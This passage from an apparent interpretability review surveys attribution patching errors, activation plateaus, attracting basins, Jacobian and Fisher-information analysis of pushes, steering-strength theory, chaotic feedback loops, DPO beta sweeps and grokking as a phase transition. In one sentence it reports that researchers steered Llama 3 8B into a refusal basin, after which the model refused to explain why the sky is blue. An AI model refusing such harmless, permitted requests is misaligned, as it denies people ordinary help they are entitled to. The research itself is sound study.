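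Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also propose working backwards from a desired change to find where to push, and using responses in a small model to find promising sites in a larger one. They have not tested either idea.

### Attribution patching and its errors

Interpretability researchers used the same gradient before anyone described it in terms of fields. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates each effect as a·δ, where δ is the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts. One backward pass gives the estimates for all components.

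Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez acknowledge that their prediction formula is attribution patching in field notation. The Green function is a Jacobian and the composition rule is the chain rule, so neither makes new predictions possible. The field language is useful for drawing attention to checks, such as superposition, that show when a linear estimate is reliable. It might add more if the proposals for working backwards and for transfer between models succeed.

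Attribution patching also tests how well linear response works for pushes as large as the difference between two prompts. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates were fairly weakly related to the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large. In one case examined in detail, the response flattened as the push grew, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the effect.

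*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the two methods on fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error for the five most important components varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, when its true rank was 7th.

To find out where the errors come from, they expanded the effect to second order:

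effect ≈ a·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to the activation. They found that the second term depends mostly on how later layers respond. The curvature of the component's own nonlinearity was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network (r = 0.04). One therefore can't judge whether a linear prediction is safe by examining only the component that receives the push.

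Including the second term reduced the error from 18% to 12% when GPT-2 had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to. Splitting the push into five steps and correcting each one reduced it to 3%. The correction helped much less with factual recall. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell only from 53% to 49%, even with five steps. In Pythia-410M, it fell from 69% to 64%, and averaging the gradient over ten points along the path also gave 64%. That average must give the exact effect with enough points, so the remaining error may be because much of the change happens within a stretch of the path too short for ten points to capture.

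A high ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term also suggests that an estimate may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. Someone predicting a flip distance could calculate this ratio for their push before trusting the prediction.

The errors also follow patterns. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80% of the error. Many errors on the same prompt had the same sign, so measuring a few components exactly gave a correction for the rest. On single prompts in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation only for exact measurements. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the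 error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. But a fragile decision concerns one prompt, and an accurate average can hide large errors on individual prompts.

#### Saturation and self-repair

Saturation in attention is a well-known cause of error. An attention head uses a softmax function to turn scores into weights over positions that add up to one. When a position's weight is close to zero or one, a small change in its score has almost no effect. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as a source of false negatives, which are important components that attribution patching estimates to have a small effect. It proposes recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the linear approximation only for the rest of the network.

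A linear prediction can greatly underestimate a change in attention. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after the score has changed by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.001, a change of 6.9 raises the weight to about 0.5. The gradient at the starting point predicts an increase of only 0.007, about 70 times too small. How much this matters depends on the kind of push. Swapping a whole activation between prompts kept 90% of its effect when the researchers froze the attention weights. But directions trained to change an answer worked largely through the attention weights at the position where the answer was read.

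Self-repair causes a different error. When a component fails or changes, later components sometimes compensate. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of this behaviour, including one by McGrath and colleagues, who named it the Hydra effect. The gradient includes any compensation for very small pushes, but that compensation may stop as the pushes get larger.

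Suppose a push directly lowers the margin by 1 per unit, and later layers restore 0.9 of each unit up to a total of 0.9. If the margin starts at 2, the choice flips at a push of 2.9 units, because the compensation stops growing after the first unit. Linear extrapolation from the initial sensitivity of 0.1 would instead predict a flip at 20 units. A small gradient can therefore mean either that a direction is irrelevant or that two large effects cancel.

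### Activation plateaus and stable regions

Some of the clearest failures of linear prediction appear when researchers move an activation gradually from one prompt to another. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a mixture of the two prompts' activations, and changed the proportions in small steps.

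For dissimilar prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus, and Janiak and colleagues call the surrounding areas of activation space stable regions. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. When the two prompts had similar meanings, as with "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output usually changed more steadily.

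A gradient taken on a plateau gives almost no information about where the plateau ends. Suppose the margin along some direction is y = 2 tanh(5 − t), where t is the size of the push and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The margin starts at about 2, and the choice flips at t = 5. But the margin initially falls by only about 0.00036 per unit of push, so extrapolating from the gradient puts the flip at about t = 5,500. At t = 4, the same method gives a remaining distance of about 1.8, much closer to the true distance of 1.

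The gradient can also rank directions wrongly. If the margin along another direction is 2 tanh((8 − t)/2), the slope at the start is nearly four times as steep, yet the choice flips later, at t = 8. The gradient is probably more useful for decisions with small margins, because some of these are already near an edge, and most misleading for choices that look safe. A useful test would compare the predicted distance with the push that actually flips the choice, across several hundred decisions.

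Training produces the plateaus. With random weights, the output changed almost in proportion to the mixture. The jump became sharper during training and was sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. This resembles how a phase transition sharpens as a magnet grows, but a larger language model is a separately trained network, not a bigger sample of the same material. Janiak and colleagues found similar behaviour in several model families but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026).

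Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the push from the measurement. The layers' Jacobians multiply, so a modest effect in each layer can build up. If each of 20 layers stretches distances by 20% near a plateau's edge, distances grow by a factor of 38 in total. If each layer shrinks distances by 10% elsewhere, only 12% of a disturbance remains after all 20. Finlayson and colleagues attribute most of this correction of disturbances to the MLPs.

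### Basins and steering

Finlayson and colleagues looked for the edges directly in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They rotated an activation while keeping its length constant, and measured how far the output of several layers moved per degree of rotation. Activations from real text lay in regions where the output moved slowly, and pairs of them usually had a barrier between them where the output moved fast. Pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually had no barrier. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an area under the curve of 0.94 to 0.996, depending on the model.

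The researchers call the slow regions attracting basins. In physics, a system approaches an attractor as the same dynamics act on it repeatedly, whereas a transformer passes each activation through a fixed number of different layers. The measurements support part of the analogy, because the layers pulled nearby activations together and artificial activations behaved more like real ones after passing through more layers.

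Moving an activation across a barrier can change a decision. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, researchers found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. When they moved the activation at the first token of the response into the refusal basin, the model refused to explain why the sky is blue.

They also used basins to predict how far to push. When steering English text towards Chinese, they chose the strength separately for each token so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the next basin. On web text, the model's top choice was then a Chinese token 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength they had found on Wikipedia. Choosing each strength by checking the model's output gave 82.4%. The improvement over a fixed strength is modest, but the method successfully predicts a suitable distance from the geometry of the edges, without checking the model's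 output. It requires scanning a whole path, because a single gradient is not enough.

### Searching with the Jacobian

The activation sensitivity gives a direction for one chosen pair of answers. Researchers who don't know which answer might replace the favoured one can look for directions that change the output a lot in general. One method uses J, the Jacobian from the residual stream at one layer to the final residual stream. Any push can be split into parts along J's right singular vectors v₁, v₂, and so on, which are perpendicular to each other. The layers multiply the size of the part along each vᵢ by its singular value σᵢ, so the directions with the largest singular values have the largest effects.

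The Jacobian's singular values are very uneven in language models. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that the singular values of the average Jacobian at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fall off quickly, so a few directions account for most of the effect on the output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) fits power laws to the singular values of exact Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in four language models.

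Some of these directions have a recognisable meaning. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes the Jacobian with certain nonlinear parts of the network held fixed, then converts its top singular vectors into tokens. For a prompt about a bridge, the vectors from later layers gave words such as "bridge" and "Golden", but those from early layers gave nothing intelligible.

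A large singular value doesn't show that a particular choice is fragile. The activation sensitivity is a = Jᵀr, where r is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the final residual stream. If pushing along v₁ changes the final vector only at right angles to r, the logit difference stays the same to first order. An average Jacobian can also miss a direction that matters for only one prompt.

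### Measuring pushes with Fisher information

Fisher information takes the search a step further by measuring how much a push changes the model's probabilities. For a small push δ,

KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀFJ.

F is the Fisher information of the next-token probabilities with respect to the final residual stream. It weights changes in each token's logit in proportion to the probability the model assigns to that token. Small pushes change the prediction most along the eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues.

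The formula is accurate for small enough pushes. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared it with 99 measurements in 11 models, with pushes at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi also found that the eigenvalues of the output's Fisher information fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, from the 2nd to the 80th. A push along the 80th direction therefore has about a fortieth of the effect of an equally long push along the 2nd.

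This accuracy does not extend to changes as large as replacing a word. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token. They treated each replacement as a push on the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They tested whether the Fisher length of the push, √(δᵀGδ), ranked the versions by how much they changed the model's next-token probabilities.

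| Measure of the replacement's size | Rank correlation, Qwen3-0.6B | Rank correlation, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Fisher length at the original message | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Fisher length at the new message | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Fisher length added up along the path | 0.90 | 0.94 |

In Qwen3-0.6B, the Fisher length at the original message was hardly better than ordinary distance, which ignores the model. The high correlations in the last row are less surprising, because the small changes in output along a path should add up to roughly the total change. Calculating them also takes more work than running the new message. The low correlations at the starting point are the important result, because they show that a local measurement reveals little about the effect of a realistic change in wording.

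Halfway along the path, the Fisher length of the same push was about four times its average at the two ends in GPT-2, and about 1.6 times in Qwen3. Cavanagh and colleagues point out that the models are more sensitive at these halfway vectors, which don't correspond to any real token. One would expect this pattern if real inputs lie on plateaus with steeper regions between them.

Fisher information can fail to indicate an approaching flip even when the logit difference is linear. For a choice between two answers, it equals p(1 − p) times the squared sensitivity of the logit difference, where p is the probability of the favoured answer. As the margin falls from 5 to zero, p(1 − p) rises from 0.0066 to 0.25, so the Fisher information grows 38-fold even if a, the gradient of the logit difference, stays the same. The margin divided by the length of a predicts the flip better, because it keeps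 the size of the margin separate from the rate at which a push reduces it.

#### The shape of a plateau's edge

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether a matrix like G could at least describe the shape of a plateau's edge. They rotated activations at layer 2 towards a chosen direction until the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. They then repeated this for mixtures of two directions, and fitted the curve

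xᵖ + yᵖ = 1,

where x and y are the parts of the push along the two directions, each divided by the push that reaches the threshold in that direction alone. Any quadratic form gives p = 2, which is a circle in these units. If p is larger, the curve bulges outwards and a mixture has to go further than either direction alone.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as sentences about men and women, and 2.02 for random directions. Directions from contrasting prompts also gave exponents above 2 in five other models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see this as a sign that models respond to meaningful directions while suppressing mixtures of them, which would help a network store more concepts than it has dimensions. They also discuss other explanations for the plateaus, such as a general robustness that models learn in training.

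The departure from a quadratic form is consistent but small. An even mixture of two directions has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a single direction, which is about 5% further for p = 2.3. A matrix could therefore describe the shape of the edge fairly well for such pairs if someone had measured the distance to the edge in each direction. The value of G at the starting point does not give that distance.

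#### Changing one answer and little else

Fisher information has been more successful for choosing how to change an answer without disturbing the rest of the output. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with q, the gradient of a score for the property to be changed. Among all pushes that change this score by a given amount, the one that least affects the model's probabilities points along G⁻¹q rather than q, where G is the Fisher information matrix.

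Suppose q = (1, 1) and G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. To raise the score by 2, a push δ along the gradient adds 1 in each direction, which makes ½δᵀGδ equal to 50.5. The better push adds about 0.02 in the first direction and 1.98 in the second. It raises the score by the same amount, but its ½δᵀGδ is only about 2.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". They compared how much each steering method disturbed unrelated tokens when all the methods shifted the probability towards the new form by the same amount. The other methods typically disturbed those tokens 1.4 to 6.5 times as much as theirs in GPT-2 small, and 1.8 to 3.6 times as much in the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models. Part of that advantage could come from starting with a better direction, so they also ran their method with G replaced by the identity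 matrix. This version typically caused 1.3 times as much disturbance as the original in GPT-2 small, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B.

These pushes were too large for one local calculation, so the researchers moved in steps and recalculated the direction along the way. In the 8-billion-parameter models, they kept the Jacobian fixed between steps to save computation, and the method still outperformed the alternatives in most cases. A local metric can therefore be accurate enough to choose a direction even when it can't accurately predict how large a push is needed.

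## Experiments that vary one control setting and look for sudden change

The gradient at one activation often can't predict how large a change will flip the model's choice. Researchers can measure this by varying one setting, such as steering strength, over a wide range and recording what the model does. The resulting curve is often flat, then steep, then flat again. A magnet passing through its transition produces a similar curve, but so do very simple systems with no transition.

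### Steep curves without a transition

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the probability of the first is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−km)),

where m is the logit difference and k sets the steepness (for a model that samples its answer, k is one over the sampling temperature). The slope of this logistic curve is kp(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of k/4 at p = ½. If the first answer counts as 1 and the second as 0, the variance of the choice is p(1 − p), which also peaks at p = ½. A "susceptibility peak" at a decision boundary is therefore automatic. A single spin in a magnetic field follows the same formula, and a single spin has no phase transition.

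Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, found this curve almost exactly. They steered seven language models from a short time horizon towards a long one, and used a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) to read the horizon from the last layer. Across 468 sweeps of steering strength, logistic fits had a median R² of 0.99999. Steering in the deepest quarter of the layers gave curves about three times as steep as steering in the shallowest quarter, and they compare the deep layers to a step function. However, the probe applies a logistic function to a weighted sum of activations. If that sum changes in proportion to steering strength, the curve has to be logistic, and a steeper curve only means that the sum changes more for the same increase in steering strength.

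Varying two settings together can produce what looks like a phase diagram. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked models whether they would say various statements that fit a persona, such as a narcissist. They varied the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt, up to 128. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona's answer adds a term proportional to the steering strength and a term that grows more slowly than the number of examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions at steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

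On a chart of steering strength against number of examples, the choice changes abruptly at the curve where the log-odds are zero. Bigelow and colleagues call the regions on either side phases, although the formula is smooth everywhere. The formula is still useful for fragile decisions because it predicts how many examples will flip the choice at a given steering strength.

### Evidence that would show a transition

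Phase transitions come from interactions between a system's parts. In an Ising magnet, spins form clusters near the critical point, so the variance of the total magnetization, divided by the number of spins, has a peak that grows with the size of the grid. For independent spins, this ratio doesn't depend on the number of spins. A response curve that is steeper in a larger system is weaker evidence of a phase transition, because independent spins can produce one too. The majority vote of 101 independent spins, for example, responds about eight times as steeply to a change in their individual probabilities as one spin does.

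Scaling collapse is a more demanding test. Near a continuous transition, curves for systems of different size L should fall on top of one another when plotted against the distance from the critical point multiplied by L^(1/ν), where ν is a fixed exponent. For the two-dimensional Ising magnet, ν is 1, so doubling the grid's side length halves the width of the transition.

Other evidence comes from how a system changes over time. The standard model of one stable state giving way to two is

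dx/dt = h + rx − x³,

where x is the order parameter, h is the push and r is the control parameter. When r is negative and h is zero, x settles at 0. A small push moves it to about h/|r|, so the susceptibility is 1 at r = −1, 10 at r = −0.1 and 100 at r = −0.01. Recovery slows down by the same factor. A small disturbance shrinks as e^(−|r|t), so it takes 1, 10 or 100 units of time to fall to about a third of its size. The range of linear response also becomes very small. At r = −0.01, a push of 0.001 should move x to 0.1, but the x³ term stops it at 0.068.

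When r is positive, x has two stable states. At r = 1 and h = 0, they are x = −1 and x = 1. If x starts at −1 and h slowly increases, x stays negative until h reaches 0.385. The negative state then disappears and x jumps to about 1.15. To bring x back, h has to fall to −0.385. Between these two values of h, x shows hysteresis, like the cold magnet.

A single forward pass can't show hysteresis. With the prompt and weights fixed, a given steering strength produces the same output whether the experimenter raised or lowered the strength to reach it. Hysteresis requires something that carries over from one setting to the next, such as output that the model reads back as input or weights that continue to train.

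### System size in a network

A physicist can enlarge a magnet by adding more of the same material. Among neural networks, the closest equivalent is a Hopfield network, which stores patterns in the connections between N interacting units. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) simulated networks of this type and increased the load, which is the number of stored patterns per unit. Recall failed more abruptly in larger networks, and the curves of a related measure for different network sizes crossed near the same critical load.

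Other studies also measure network size by the number of units. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) reports that the range of noise levels over which accuracy collapses narrows as networks get larger. In *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025), the sharpness of the change grows as a power of network size, but the input strength at which it occurs approaches zero. A discontinuity may therefore appear only if one rescales the input strength so that the transition stays at a nonzero value.

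Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, object to varying width, depth or parameter count because this produces a different class of model. They instead kept a small transformer fixed and enlarged its task, addition modulo a prime p. Their control parameter was the fraction of all possible sums included in the training data. Their order parameter measured how strongly the network's internal vectors concentrated along five directions.

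Bi and colleagues trained 50 copies at each setting. The order parameter rose more steeply for larger primes. They also computed a ratio of its moments, similar to one that physicists use to locate critical points, and the curves for different primes crossed near a training fraction of 0.4. The peak variance between copies grew with the prime, and a power law fitted this growth clearly better than a formula that levels off. These results are much stronger evidence of a phase transition than one steep curve. But the primes in the more detailed sweep ranged only from 149 to 397, and the power law was compared with only one simple alternative. They could not determine whether the transition was continuous or discontinuous.

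*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) also uses the modulus as the system size and reports a scaling collapse over 350 training runs. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) uses the number of training examples instead and presents collapses with two scaling formulas, each with two adjustable parameters. If both formulas can bring the curves together, a collapse alone doesn't identify the type of transition. One of the fitted exponents is ν = 8.1, so ten times as much data would narrow the transition by only a quarter. Distinguishing that from a transition that stops sharpening would require a very wide range of dataset sizes.

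All of these choices require training new networks. For pretrained language models, researchers have only Janiak and colleagues' rough comparison of activation plateaus across model sizes.

### Steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the effect of steering strength in a simplified language model. Each prompt has its own freely adjustable vector, and the logits depend linearly on that vector. The vocabulary is divided into concepts, and a token is more likely after a prompt from its own concept. They also assumed that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly.

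The steering vector is the usual difference of averages between prompts that show the target concept and prompts that don't. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the first group of prompts minus its average after the second. Steering with strength α multiplies the token's original probability by e^(αM(z)), and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one.

This has the same form as a Boltzmann distribution in a field, with α as the field and M as the magnetization. The fluctuation–dissipation identity therefore holds exactly, with the model's random choice of token as the source of fluctuations. The average of M increases with α at a rate equal to the variance of M. The probability p of a single token changes at the rate

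dp/dα = p(M(z) − ⟨M⟩),

so it rises while M(z) is above the average and falls once the average has overtaken it.

Suppose three tokens have M values of 0, 1 and 2 and start with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The second token's probability peaks at 32% at α = 2.25, where the average of M reaches 1. By α = 5 it has fallen to about 6%, and the third token has 94%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this rise and fall a bump, and prove that it occurs for every token except those with the highest or lowest M. Tokens from the target concept peak at a higher α than other tokens. A moderate α can therefore favour the concept before the output narrows to a few words.

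The total probability of the target concept follows a tanh curve, which is a shifted and rescaled logistic curve, but the curve's input can be a nonlinear function of the steering strength α. The theory also predicts that the average loss rises as α² for small α, with a coefficient of half the average variance of M. There is no linear term because the loss starts at its minimum. In a real transformer, unlike in the simplified model, the loss levels off at very large α, because the final normalization step fixes the length of the vector and the output comes to depend only on the steering direction.

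The researchers checked these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and medicine, and found the bumps across models and concepts. The loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped near zero steering strength and flat at large strengths, as predicted. To measure how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge them. Most curves of concept frequency against steering strength were S-shaped, but some were not, because at certain strengths the most likely token was a punctuation mark and the text degenerated. At large strengths, the tokens with the most extreme M dominated when the researchers steered at the final layer, but generally not when they steered at middle layers.

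The theory explains the S-shaped curves without a phase transition, and the experiments did not test for one by measuring growth with system size or scaling collapse. For fragile decisions, the theory's most useful prediction is the value of α at which a choice flips. If the favoured token has a margin of 2 and its rival's M is larger by 0.5, the two tokens should become equally likely at α = 4. This prediction would be exact if the logits changed linearly with α, but plateaus and saturation in real models can make it wrong.

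### Feeding a model's output back to it

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Timothy Jones gives a language model a state that carries over from one step to the next, which a single forward pass lacks. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one input vector and computes probabilities for the next token. The program then averages all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, and replaces the input vector with this average. Repeating this gives a sequence of vectors, each determined entirely by the one before. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model Jones studied most closely, each vector has 896 numbers.

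Unlike ordinary text generation, Jones's loop selects no token and keeps only its last vector instead of a growing context. Some recent reasoning methods also feed averaged embeddings back to the model, but their context normally grows.

The two control parameters are the temperature T and the steering strength. The main steering vector is the difference between the model's activations on philosophical and neutral sentences, added at every position after a middle layer. The length of the added vector reached about 13% of the typical length of the residual vector, but most of the detailed results come from 6% to 8%. The actual difference between the two groups of sentences was about 4.3%.

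Depending on the settings, the sequence settles into a repeating cycle or becomes chaotic, where small differences between two copies grow until the copies are unrelated. One cycle alternates between vectors whose most likely tokens are " is" and " it". At a temperature of about 0.77, this cycle meets an unstable cycle and both disappear when the steering strength passes 6.279827%, just as the negative state meets an unstable state and disappears at h = 0.385 in the cubic model.

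Just beyond such a point, the system should slow down as it passes the place where the stable state used to be. Jones calculated the delay from the network's first and second derivatives, with no fitted parameters. The predicted and measured passages both took 144 double steps at a strength 0.0003 percentage points past the boundary, and 14 at 0.01 percentage points past it. Jones then located four new boundaries and wrote down 48 predictions before running the tests. A continuous version of the formula was right to within one step in 42 cases, and its other six predictions were 3% to 5% too short. Jones had designated a different version as the main forecast for the first half of the tests, and 41 of the 48 designated forecasts were right to within one step.

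The loop also has more than one stable state at some settings. Jones used interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed error bounds, to prove that a two-step cycle and a three-step cycle are both stable at one setting. One corresponds to " is it" repeated and the other to paragraphs that begin "The existence". In one region of the settings, eight scans with different starting points or sweep directions found both families of cycles at about a fifth of the grid points. The loop therefore meets the tests of slow dynamics and dependence on history. It doesn't need to show growth with system size, because Jones found bifurcations, which are changes in the stable states of a deterministic system and can be perfectly sharp in a network of fixed size.

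The logistic curve helps explain the instability. The loop's derivative is the network's Jacobian multiplied by the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token distribution, divided by T. For two competing tokens, this covariance contains the logistic curve's factor p(1 − p). In a single choice, this factor only makes the curve steep near a tie, but in a loop it multiplies the difference between two copies at every step. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Jones found that the extra growth under steering came mainly from this competition between tokens. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, a difference of one in a million would grow into a completely different state within roughly 15 to 50 steps at the largest growth rates without steering.

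Even rounding errors can have this effect. Computers add numbers in a slightly different order when they process requests in different groups, which changes the rounding. Changing only the grouping changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. The loop's growth rate can therefore be used to predict which outputs will change under a tiny disturbance.

The meaning of the steering vector mattered less. On one grid of settings, the philosophy vector made 6.8% of points chaotic, while three random vectors of the same length made 7.6%, 8.3% and 12.5% chaotic. A chaotic response to steering is therefore poor evidence that the vector represents a concept important to the model.

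There is little evidence that these results apply to ordinary text. Jones replaced the full average with an average over randomly sampled tokens and measured how long the loop stayed near the vanished cycle. At the smallest distance tested, this time fell from 120 steps with the full average to about 8 with 8 samples and about 11 with 64. Ordinary generation uses one sample. In a test on 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loops were chaotic, but the gap disappeared after Jones adjusted for problem difficulty. Jones does not claim that ordinary generation is chaotic in this sense.

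### Preference-tuning strength

Training also carries a state over from one setting to the next, since the weights keep a record of earlier steps. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, varied a setting of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Let u be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the same amount for the rejected answer. The loss for the pair is

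log(1 + e^(−βu)).

This loss falls to 0.05 when u reaches about 30 if β is 0.1, or about 300 if β is 0.01. A smaller β therefore encourages the model to move further from its starting point. This is consistent with the standard derivation of DPO, in which β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Pollanen instead treats a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure", though a later passage suggests that a large β may constrain the updates. Each run lasted only 200 steps, so it may have ended long before the preference and the penalty balanced. Conclusions about too much or too little pressure depend on which reading of β is right, though the measurements do not.

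The sweep covered 13 values of β and three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Every run started from a fresh copy of the model. Pollanen then scored the model on 14 short tests of logic, arithmetic, formatting, resistance to false claims and handling of negation. Each score is the log-probability margin between the right and wrong answers, adjusted for length. It is positive when the right answer is more probable after that adjustment. The table gives part of the sweep for Mistral-7B.

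| β | Average logic score | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 1.4 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | 5.3 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | 4.5 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | 4.5 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 | 6.9 |

The logic score is positive only in a narrow band. The step-to-step variation of the preference margin during training also fell by 37% between 0.008 and 0.009. Pollanen describes the band as a phase transition and points to high variation between random seeds near its edge.

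The sign changes in the logic score are weak evidence of a transition. At β = 0.006, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.13, similar to the largest positive score in the table. In a later experiment, five runs at β = 0.010 averaged +0.29, while the table gives +0.04 for the same recipe. The logic score also averages only three questions. In the main sweep, the model favoured the right answer at every β for one question, at no β for another, and only at β = 0.001 for the third. The average changed sign at the edges of the band, but none of the three answers flipped there.

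High variation between seeds is also expected near any steep part of a curve, since small random differences have larger effects there. The other two models had no such band. Logic scores for LLaMA-2-7B stayed negative throughout, and those for Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the preference margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 values of β. The runs that best separated preferred from rejected answers tended to have the lowest logic scores, so someone who chose β by the preference margin would probably have chosen badly. The correlation doesn't suggest a transition, because two quantities that both change gradually with β can be this strongly correlated. In Mistral-7B, the correlation was +0.27.

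To test for hysteresis, Pollanen trained Mistral-7B to the same final β by two paths, with five seeds each. One path used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The other used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200. The average logic score was +0.29 after the direct path and −0.12 after the indirect one (p = 0.032 in a paired t-test). Formatting scores and resistance to false claims were also lower after the indirect path, but the difference in resistance was not statistically significant. A test that makes fewer assumptions gave p = 0.0625 for logic, the lowest value it can give with five pairs.

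The indirect path had twice as many training steps, so extra training alone could explain the difference. Even with equal training, a difference between the paths wouldn't show that there are two stable states, because a slow system can look as if it has hysteresis when the experimenter doesn't wait long enough. For example, the cubic model at r = −0.01 has only one stable state, but two copies that start slightly apart still have 61% of their initial difference after 50 units of time.

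Pollanen uses "phase transition" and "hysteresis" as operational descriptions of sharp changes, sensitivity to the seed and dependence on the training path, and explicitly makes no claim about critical exponents or universality. By the stricter tests, the study offers some evidence of path dependence, but it did not measure recovery times or attempt a scaling collapse, and it used only one model size. The simplest control would be a run of 400 steps at β = 0.01. If the difference between the paths remained after this control, researchers could raise and lower β in small steps, train much longer at each one, and check whether the results still depended on the direction.

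## Studies of sudden change during training and fine-tuning

Neural networks sometimes change abruptly during training, or when researchers use more data or a larger model. People often call these changes phase transitions. This description is easiest to test in small networks, because physicists can calculate beforehand what should change and at which setting.

### Grokking as a first-order transition

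Grokking is late, sudden generalization. A network first memorizes its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, it quickly becomes accurate on new examples too.

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives a sudden change of this kind mathematically. The network has one hidden layer and learns to imitate a fixed rule, called the teacher, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, z = w*·x, and outputs z + ε(z³ − 3z), with ε = −0.3. The order parameter is the overlap Φ = w·w* between one hidden neuron's weights w and the teacher's weights w*. It is near 0 when the neuron has not specialised in the teacher's direction and near 1 or −1 when it has.

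They trained with added noise until the weights reached equilibrium, so the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution. The probability of an overlap is then proportional to exp(−dS(Φ)), where d is the number of inputs and S is a curve with several valleys. With d = 150, a valley that is 0.1 higher than another is about 3 million times less likely, so nearly all neurons sit in the deepest one. At first that is the valley at Φ = 0. The valleys near 1 and −1 sink as the control parameter

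u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN)

rises, where n is the number of training examples, N is the number of hidden neurons, σ² is the strength of the noise and σₐ² sets the size of the output weights. The theory predicts that all three valleys become equally deep at u ≈ 30.2. The transition is first-order because the new valleys are far from the old one, so a neuron's overlap jumps instead of growing gradually.

For the settings Rubin and colleagues used in their simulations, u reaches 30.2 when the noise σ² falls to 0.18. They trained ensembles of 200 networks of increasing size and found that the cubic part of the teacher's rule began to appear in the output at about that noise level. The change also became sharper in larger networks, as expected in a phase transition. This test is much stricter than fitting a curve to a steep result, because they calculated the transition point from the theory without using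 the simulations.

The network's output changes continuously even though individual neurons jump. When a few neurons specialise, the remaining error shrinks, which weakens the pull on the other neurons. The valleys therefore stay equally deep over a range of settings while the share of specialised neurons grows. Physicists call this a mixed phase, which also occurs when droplets form in a vapour.

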